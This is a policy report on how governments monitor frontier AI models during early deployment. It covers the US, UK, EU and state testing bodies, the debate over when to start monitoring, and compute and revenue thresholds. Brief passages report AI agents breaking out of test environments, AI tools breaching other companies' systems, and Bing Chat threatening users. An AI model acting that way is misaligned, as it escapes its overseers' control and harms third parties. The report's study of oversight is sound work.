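# Government monitoring of powerful AI systems during early deployment

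## What government monitoring of new AI systems involves

Government monitoring of AI means that a public body repeatedly gathers information about what AI systems can do and what happens when people use them. Most of the current debate about it concerns a model's early deployment, which runs from its first use inside the company that built it, through release to a few selected partners, to the first months of public availability. During this period, the developer (the company that trains the model and decides how to release it) knows much more about the model than any official does. Governments in Washington, London, Brussels and some American state capitals have spent 2025 and 2026 trying to narrow that gap, though only some of them can legally require companies to hand over information rather than just ask for it.

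### What a frontier model is

This monitoring covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. A program that only predicts the toxicity of molecules is not a frontier model, even if its output could be dangerous. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* that more targeted rules may suit such programs better.

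Writers differ on whether danger belongs in the definition. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, go by capability alone and count systems "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". Anderljung and colleagues count highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They say "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows whether the danger is real. But this makes the definition hard to apply, because an official would have to examine a model to find out whether the definition covers it. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a regulation and suggested, as a first approximation, looking at models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

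### From training to general release

The developer first trains a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, using a computer to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. The developer then trains it further to be useful and to refuse certain requests. Internal use can begin as soon as the model works. Staff use it to write code or run experiments, sometimes before anyone outside has heard of it. In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected outsiders, such as security firms or power grid operators, so they can use the model and prepare for it before everyone else. In the general release, which comes last, the developer either keeps the model on its own servers and lets the public use it through a chatbot or programming interface, or makes it "open-weight" by publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run it.

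Not every model passes through all of this. Developers can skip the limited release, and they can keep a model in-house for good.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a recent example of a model that outsiders could study only late. Z.ai released it as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of a testing unit in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anyone with enough hardware could then run or retrain the model, and Z.ai could not recall the copies. The US unit also assessed it, but only after Z.ai's staff had trained the model and first put it to use. What the staff learned during those stages stayed with the company unless it chose to publish it.

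### What the developer sees and what a government sees

While a model is in training, government officials and other outsiders can count data centres and chip purchases and read the company's announcements, so they know very little about the model itself. The developer knows more because it has the training data, the amount of computing power used, and the test scores of intermediate versions. But even the developer's knowledge is incomplete, since dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out. Some may be discovered only after release, when people find new ways of getting more out of the model.

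Governments can probably see least of a new model while its developer is using it internally. There is no product to buy and test, and the records of what staff and their AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) did with the model are on the company's own machines. Trouble at this stage can still reach outsiders. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted agents that broke out of test environments among the incidents that have damaged public trust, and they included controls on internal deployment in a list of ten gaps that Britain should close. Officials may depend on the companies to tell them about such events. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had breached other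 companies' systems.

During a limited release, a government can test a new AI system itself if it is among those given access. The American testing unit has agreements with developers that let its evaluators examine models before and after public release, Executive Gov reported in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers don't get. Testing a version without safeguards gives evaluators an idea of what the model could do for someone who got around them. Evaluators also need the developer's logs, because testing doesn't show what the other early users are doing with the model.

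After a model's general release, officials can buy access like anyone else, run tests, read the press and look for effects in the world, such as a rise in a certain kind of fraud. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer still has more information, including users' conversations, the list of accounts it has banned and its latest changes to the model. If the model's weights are openly released, a government laboratory can examine it almost as thoroughly as the developer can, but neither can see what the copies on other people's computers are doing.

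### Measuring, monitoring, regulating and approving

"Oversight" of AI can mean any of four activities. Measuring means establishing a fact about a model at one moment, such as how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes. Monitoring means gathering such facts repeatedly, about models and their effects, to detect changes. Regulating means setting binding rules for developers, backed by penalties. Pre-release approval, often called licensing, means requiring developers to get a public body's consent before they release a model.

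A government can monitor AI systems extensively without requiring approval for their release. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing large models, covering the training, the security of the weights and the results of deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave. A company that had filed its reports could release its model without government approval. The legal basis was apparently section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, according to LawAI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Officials had mostly used that section for one-time surveys of an industry (their last survey of the AI sector dates from 1994), and LawAI found it unusual that companies now had to report on an "ongoing basis". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

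Monitoring sometimes overlaps with regulation. A duty to report is itself a binding rule, so a government that imposes one regulates what the company discloses, even if it places no limits on the model. A test before release is a form of approval only if the release depends on the result, though the two can look alike. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government early access to certain models, but the relevant section ends with a clause that rules out reading it as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

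The American unit's work on Chinese models is a good example of measuring and monitoring without regulation. According to NIST, the unit evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, in April 2026. It evaluated GLM-5.2 after that model's release in June. Each evaluation is a measurement. Comparing them over time is monitoring, and as long as Chinese companies keep publishing weights, officials can do this to see whether the models are getting better at, for example, finding security holes in software. The unit didn't need consent from DeepSeek or Z.ai because the weights could be downloaded, and it can't fine either company or keep a model off the market. Others may act on its findings. The unit has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation at the point of purchase, though a buyer who rejects a product isn't regulating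 it.

### The public bodies

The American unit is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. It is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is in line with a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". He kept the statutory definition (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so an American document about "SI systems" is about ordinary AI. NIST's own pages still use both names for the center.

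CAISI can't demand anything from a developer. It makes voluntary agreements and runs unclassified evaluations, focusing on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026) reported that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST still publishes guidance in the center's name, including a draft that is open for comment until February 2027.

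The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking for the United States, was already on a CAISI taskforce on national security risks when Executive Order 14409 gave it a much larger role. Its director now uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before outside partners get them, but the order doesn't let the NSA demand a model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that one official both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. Outsiders can't check the result because the threshold is classified. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News'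 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In a June letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited this classified process alongside reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its own test findings.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was set up in November 2023 and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). That may change, because in October 2026 a proposed clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the government power to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A month later, the Business, Innovation,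 Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models as a gap.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer and access to a model for evaluation, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't meet these demands. Developers can choose whether to sign the Office's code of practice, a detailed set of commitments they may use to show that they comply with the Act. They don't need the Office's approval before they release a model.

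In California, a 2025 law called SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, which gives the state limited information about the stage governments see least. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, gives a similar role to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both states can require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but they need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

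CAISI and UK AISI have tested frontier models the longest, but they are among the bodies that can only ask developers for access to them.

### The order of the work

Narayanan and colleagues analyzed five proposals for governing AI by asking why, what, who and how. They left out *when* because the proposals rarely discussed the order of events. But a public body has to decide when monitoring should start, and then which systems and companies to watch, since it can't watch them all. After that, it needs to get information from the developers, by legal right or by request. It also needs to test the model itself, preferably while only a few outsiders have access.

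Once the public has the model, monitoring shifts to how people are using it and to incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or came close. Somebody has to report incidents, and somebody else has to investigate them. If a result is worrying, officials might raise it privately with the developer or, where the law allows it, issue an order. All of this requires money and unusually skilled staff. The monitoring office also needs oversight, because it holds companies' secrets and can affect their business. People disagree about how much of the work governments should take on now, and the answer depends partly on how these tasks have gone where governments have tried them.

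## Deciding when monitoring should start

A government that waits for clear evidence of harm before monitoring a technology may start too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Companies have invested in the technology by then and customers depend on it, so both resist changes. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma, and the argument for monitoring AI early starts from it.

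### How far the dilemma applies to AI

To deal with this problem, Collingridge recommended watching continually for mistakes, keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Genus and Stirling complained that readers often reduce this advice to monitoring and correcting errors. Monitoring gives a government the knowledge it lacks early on, but doesn't by itself make the technology easier to change later.

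Controlling a frontier model gets harder in steps. During internal use, the developer can retrain or shelve the model and hardly anyone outside will notice. After a general release, the developer can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though customers may have built products on it. Once the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Information about the model is therefore most useful before each step. The dilemma is probably milder for AI than for a dam or a motorway, because developers replace their models often and officials can use what they learn from one model when they examine its successor.

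Collingridge relied mainly on the examples of nuclear power, pollution and the car, which have since turned out better than he expected. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, separates a society's knowledge of a risk from its capacity to control that risk, and finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a reactor accident, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone wanted strict control, so engineers built in several layers of protection. The harder cases include harms that scientists discovered only after a product was in wide use, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. The article also counts loosely defined technologies, including AI, among the harder cases, because one name covers many different activities and a rule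 written for the name applies to the wrong ones.

Frontier models fit that group only partly. Their uses are scattered, but few companies build them, so the developers are about as easy to find as reactor owners. The article's point about names does suggest that a monitoring body should track particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software, rather than "AI" in general.

### The pacing problem

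Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, explained in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that the "pacing problem" arises when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma because it would exist even if legislators knew exactly what they wanted. Marchant recalled that some people had insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote.

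Marchant proposed "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts do not directly enforce. But when he and a colleague examined 634 such programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. Soft law therefore also needs someone to monitor whether organisations keep their commitments.

Others see the pacing problem as a reason for legislators to hold back. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, described premature regulation and ongoing study as two bad options, and judged premature regulation more damaging because legal mistakes are hard to correct. This argument opposes early rules, but if anything it favours early monitoring, which is a form of study.

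### What Whittlestone and Clark asked governments to measure

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) was an early proposal for governments to employ their own staff to measure AI continuously. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic, thought that convening experts whenever a problem came up was too slow.

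As part of this work, officials would test AI systems already in use for bias and for reliability in unfamiliar conditions, count the cases in which they caused harm, and record which industries were adopting them. Whittlestone and Clark used as their model a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups. They wanted officials to produce such results continuously instead of through occasional audits.

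In the other part, officials would follow research papers, scores on standard tests, the size of training datasets and the computing power behind new systems to see which abilities were improving before companies turned them into products. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, each for a policymaker with a specific need. They feared that a government might otherwise create a measurement body whose findings never reached anyone making decisions.

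They wanted governments to look at what was commercially available and learn only what "a standard customer could expect to get", without privileged access to companies. They gave no reason for this limit. They may have thought privileged access unnecessary, since they pointed out elsewhere that AI researchers already published plenty of data that governments could use. They allowed some exceptions in national security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

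This limit has become more of a problem. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that before 2020, outsiders could get the code, models and methods behind most leading systems, but that developers have since become more selective about what they share. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Customers could see this behaviour, but only Microsoft knew which technical and management decisions had led to it, and the company never published a report. Customers also cannot observe a model that its developer is still using only internally.

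### Three predictions, five years on

Whittlestone and Clark predicted what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not adopt their proposal. The prediction is hard to test because they set no dates and predicted only "some version" of each outcome. Britain and the United States also adopted part of the proposal by setting up testing institutes, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

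They expected companies to exploit the lack of measurement by deploying AI that harmed other people, while governments lacked the tools to respond. The harms did occur, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drawing on an international scientific review, listed scams, sexual images made without consent and violations of privacy among those with clear evidence. Governments were also slow to get the tools. The European Commission's power to fine dates only from August 2026, and the American and British institutes still depend on goodwill. It is much less clear that companies exploited the lack of measurement, because criminals who use a chatbot to write scam messages cause harm whether or not an official has measured the chatbot.

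They also expected the gap in knowledge between governments and companies to widen, so that new systems would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, imprecise laws. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy, found that discussion in American states did start late, only after AI was in wide use.

The best example of imprecise drafting is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, as Winter and Bullock pointed out in *Radical Optionality* (2026). Whittlestone and Clark had suggested that governments track the computing power and money behind new systems, and doing so might have warned the drafters. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which California passed in 2025,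 mainly requires developers to provide information. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that governments would be surprised more than the prediction that they would pass bad laws.

Finally, they thought that private money would fill the gap with measurement schemes serving narrow commercial interests. Companies did fill it, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* drew much of its evidence that risks had grown since the veto from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about their own models. These documents were more than advertising. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4. Still, officials who depend on such documents see only what a company chose to test and publish.

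The evidence on lobbying is also mixed. *Regulating AI* found that industry carried disproportionate weight in contributions to state committees. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations in their public comments on federal AI policy.

### The four assumptions of "Radical Optionality"

Winter and Bullock made a more ambitious argument in April 2026. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to spend generously on gathering information, testing models and hiring experts so that they can regulate well later. They call this approach "radical optionality" because it keeps as many options open as possible. Their argument rests on four assumptions.

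Winter and Bullock's first assumption is that there is a real possibility of "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They don't defend this assumption in their essay. Their proposal to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" depends on it, but a modest monitoring programme doesn't. Whittlestone and Clark justified theirs with ordinary problems such as biased facial recognition and faked videos.

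The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Winter and Bullock cite governments' poor record of forecasting technology as evidence. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

Others conclude from the same record that governments should do less. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) traced a pattern of wonder, fear and hasty legislation from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT. He argued that legislators can't gather the scattered, changing knowledge that good rules for a new technology would require. In his view, courts should apply old, general law, such as fraud or negligence law, to whatever harm occurs.

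Bad forecasting is a stronger objection to detailed rules than to monitoring. An official who measures the wrong thing wastes some money but can measure something else the next year, while a wrong rule binds a whole industry until someone repeals it. Bad forecasts can still misdirect monitoring, though. The 2021 proposal covers computer vision, facial recognition and robots at length but has little about general-purpose chatbots, so a body that had followed it closely would soon have had to change what it measured. The proposal does include computing power and automated attacks on software, which officials now care about a great deal.

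Dickinson's alternative also depends on information, because a court can apply negligence law only if someone can show what the company knew. Casper and colleagues quoted legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing. A duty to report test results would create some of the records the courts would need.

The third assumption is that a technology with civilian and military uses on this scale will inevitably bring some government oversight. Winter and Bullock compare it to nuclear weapons, which nobody would leave to an unregulated market. The claim is strong, but recent American history supports it. President Trump scrapped his predecessor's reporting rules, then introduced the NSA's classified tests the following year.

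### Why the time to build matters

The last assumption is that the institutions take years to build, so a government that starts when the danger is unmistakable will be too late. Winter and Bullock mention the time needed to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, but give no figure. In the EU, for example, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began 29 months after the AI Act was passed in March 2024, though part of that delay was a deliberate transition period.

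A made-up example shows why the delay matters. Suppose that a monitoring body needs 24 months to become fully useful, and that some measure of AI capability doubles every six months. The measure doubles four times before the body is ready, so it grows 16-fold. If it doubles every three months instead, it grows 256-fold. In general, the growth is 2 raised to the power of the waiting time divided by the doubling time. The table also covers a faster build-up and a late start.

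| Illustrative case | Months until ready | Growth if the measure doubles every 6 months | Growth if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up cut to one year | 12 | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Two-year build-up, starting now | 24 | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| Two-year build-up, starting a year from now | 36 | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

If the measure is the length of software tasks a model can finish, a model that now manages one-hour tasks would manage 16-hour tasks in the slower case and 256-hour tasks, more than six working weeks, in the faster case. Doubling times can also shorten while an institution is still hiring. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had up to October 2025.

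The example is limited because a 16-fold rise in a test score doesn't mean 16 times the harm, and no measure keeps doubling forever. With such rapid change, a body that starts early but spends two years writing tests for today's models will have outdated tests when it opens. It needs to begin testing at once, on a small scale, and rewrite its tests as it grows. The pilot projects that Whittlestone and Clark proposed would allow this.

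### What early monitoring costs

Starting early is easier to justify if the burden is small. Winter and Bullock claim that gathering information hardly slows innovation. They cite the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, which would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department every few months. The companies that commented didn't object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked to change what they would report and how often, and stressed that officials must keep the information secure.

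Before sending the email, a company has to run safety tests, describe its security and have lawyers check the wording. Most of the large developers already do much of this. Casper and colleagues, who favour such duties, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to even the most burdensome ones, such as risk assessments. But nobody has measured the real cost of the Commerce Department's proposed rule, because the government abandoned it.

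Monitoring can also harm developers in ways that go beyond paperwork. A leak from a government office could give a developer's secrets to a competitor or a foreign state. Written records of danger can also help people sue the company that wrote them. Casper and colleagues welcome this effect because it encourages developers to be careful, but a company's lawyers would see it as a drawback. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more burdensome than reports and that publishing sensitive details can hurt innovation. Their claim is convincing for confidential reports from a handful of large developers about tests they already run. It weakens with each additional duty, and further if several governments ask for the same information in different forms.

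*Regulating Yesterday's Market*, in The Daily Economy, quotes with approval a different reason for caution from Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the US Justice Department. She warned that broad rules imposed on a young industry limit "the direction of innovation across the entire industry". Her warning applies to rules about what companies may build, but not to a duty to report test results, which leaves them free to build what they like.

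Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of some positive impact on so important a technology would justify a measure's cost to taxpayers "a thousand times over". That depends on how large the impact is. At 5%, the benefit has to be more than 20 times the cost. An office with a $10 million annual budget, like the American testing center, would break even if it had a 5% chance of producing a $200 million benefit for each year of spending. To justify the budget a thousand times over, the benefit would have to be $200 billion.

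The office could easily produce a benefit of $200 million by finding even one serious flaw before criminals do, so the argument works well for budgets of today's size. It doesn't show that spending should be almost unlimited, because each extra million buys less and the skilled people an office hires are then unavailable for other safety work. It also relies on the assumption that the office would only waste money in the other 95% of cases. If there were a 5% chance that the office did $200 million of damage, for instance by losing a developer's secrets to spies, the expected benefit would be zero. Winter and Bullock recommend only measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but following that advice depends mostly on judging which measures those are.

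### Early choices tend to last

Even cheap measures can be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, which is one of their reasons for not regulating yet. They consider America's hands-off approach to the early internet a success.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers warned about its weak security, and in 1988 a graduate student's program got out of his control and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents without changing the underlying design, and the weaknesses became locked in as the network grew. Both accounts can be right, since light regulation may have helped online business while neglect of security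 made the internet more dangerous. Waiting also closes off some options, because a technology's early design choices become harder to change as its use grows.

The worry about lasting rules applies when monitoring is a legal duty. If SB 1047 had become law, only another act of the legislature could have changed its $100 million threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. Dickinson is less confident in agencies, because they have to follow so many procedures that they often avoid revising their rules. An opinion article in The Fulcrum suggested passing laws with expiry dates so that legislators have to reconsider them. A testing unit that works by agreement has much less of this problem, since its staff can replace an outdated test without asking anyone.

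### Whether monitoring leads to control

Critics may also fear that a government with more ability to monitor will seek more control. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and can't promise that officials will never abuse new powers. They reply that the powers they recommend are mild and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies that hold them.

Casper and colleagues took a harder line, arguing that if reporting leads to stricter rules, it will be because policymakers found the reports persuasive, and that it would be strange to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses. That is a good answer if officials respond honestly to what they learn, but not if they use the information to harm a company they dislike. Winter and Bullock themselves thought the US Department of War appeared to be abusing its powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute,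 although those powers were unrelated to monitoring.

This objection does count against monitoring itself, because information makes government control easier, whether or not that control is wise. Legal limits, such as the clause against compulsory licensing in Trump's 2026 order, can reduce the risk.

### How much evidence to wait for

Much of the recent debate among researchers concerns how strong the evidence of danger should be before governments act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

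In 2024 seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that a high standard favours some risks over others, even though it sounds neutral, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had launched successfully nine times before it exploded.

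Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the 2024 article didn't disclose. Such ties are a reason to examine an argument closely, but they don't refute it. The historical comparisons also need care, because each side chose examples that fit its view. Casper and colleagues used tobacco and fossil fuels, where delay did great damage, while Dickinson used printing and elevators, where he thinks the fear was excessive. Neither counted how often early warnings about new technologies turned out to be right.

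Casper and colleagues more usefully separated two kinds of rules. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and "process" regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document risks or report incidents. They accepted that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but thought it was a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They listed 15 process measures and found that Britain and the United States each had only one in place in February 2025, a government institute.

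*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took a similar position in June. It argued that evidence includes simulations, tests and historical comparison as well as harm that has already happened, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would be destructive without watching one explode. It recommended transparency, access for outside researchers and incident reporting as ways to learn more.

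The other camp then moved in the same direction. In July, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy must also help to generate scientific evidence. They suggested that policymakers look for ways to get evidence faster where experts disagree about a risk. The two groups still differ over how much proof a restriction on developers would need, but both would let a government start measuring before there is proof of harm.

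Dickinson disagrees, because he thinks new laws for new technologies should be rare and general, and a reporting duty for AI developers is neither. But his objection to legislation doesn't apply to a government laboratory that buys access to a model like any other customer and tests it, which is roughly what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021.

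## Choosing which systems and companies to watch

A government laboratory that works by agreement can choose models one at a time, but a law needs a general rule so that companies know whether it covers them. Legislators and their advisers have based these rules on the computing power used in training, money, what a model can do in tests, or the company as a whole. The main laws so far combine at least two of these.

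People disagree about where to set the threshold for monitoring partly because they have different aims. The aim may be to track the newest and most capable models or to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, and a threshold that suits one aim can fail at the other.

### Computing power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (simple calculations), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act classes such models as posing "systemic risk" and requires their developers to assess and reduce the risks.

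The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later training by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and counting method.

A developer can estimate the total from two figures. These are the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual formula:

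training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is well above the EU threshold but below the American one. To reach 10^26, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the total number overestimates their training compute.

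Officials who know how many chips a company used, and for how long, can check whether its compute estimate is plausible. The Commission's other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, a common chip, the example model would need 10,000 chips running for about 12 weeks.

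The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That makes no difference to the example model, but a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 could be over the EU threshold.

The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer knows the approximate total in advance, because it has to reserve the chips. The European Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, so officials can learn about a model before there is anything to test.

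### Where the count goes wrong

The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates this with two OpenAI models from September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it clearly beat earlier models at mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also do better with more computing time per question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

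It is also unclear what belongs in the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether it should include the work of generating artificial training data, or of experiments that fail. The Commission answered some of these questions in guidelines published 11 days after their paper. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the work of generating all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, or research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans".

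That last exemption may become harder to apply as developers hand more of their research to AI agents, because the guidelines don't explain how to count an experiment that an agent learned from. The American laws are even less detailed, so the same model could be above the threshold in one place and below it in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected companies to exploit such gaps by keeping models just below a threshold.

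A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary models eventually cross it. This doesn't seem to have happened to the American threshold yet. Only the largest training runs reach 10^26, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Training cost and revenue

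Legislators often add a financial threshold to spare small companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The legislature then switched to California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. ARI would combine 10^26 operations with at least $100 million a year spent on training AI models.

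Revenue is the easiest of these figures to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Training cost is harder to check because a company that owns its chips has to decide how to price its own use of them and whether to include failed runs.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal use and sold almost nothing could stay under California's $500 million threshold for years. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to send the state its assessments of risks from internal use, even though internal use would be nearly all it did. The test also lags, because a company that first passes $500 million in February doesn't count as large until the following January.

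### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

A threshold based on training cost can quickly become outdated. In its final form, California's vetoed SB 1047 applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. DeepSeek spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of its reasoning model R1, so Winter and Bullock concluded that the bill's cost threshold would soon have been "more or less obsolete".

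The $6 million in that comparison covers only one training run of the base model. It leaves out the further training that turned the base model into R1, earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the purchase of chips, so DeepSeek spent more than that to become able to build R1. SB 1047 didn't count salaries either, but a fair comparison would at least add the cost of computing for the later training.

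Lowering the cost threshold alone would not have brought a $6 million model under the bill, because the model would also have fallen below the compute threshold. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $6 million buys three million hours, or about 5 × 10^24 operations on the Commission's assumptions. That is a twentieth of the bill's compute threshold and half of the EU's.

Whether the threshold was obsolete depends on its purpose. It would still have covered any company that spent more than $100 million to train a more capable model, so a government could have kept using it to track the leaders. But it would not have caught every model as capable as those of 2024, because other companies could catch up using methods that cost a fraction as much.

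### Tested capability

A capability test directly measures what officials worry about, and could catch a cheap model like R1 if it were dangerous enough. The American government applies one in the form of a classified threshold for hacking ability. Capability is also the underlying legal test in the EU, where a model counts as posing systemic risk if it can match the most advanced models. Exceeding the EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets that test.

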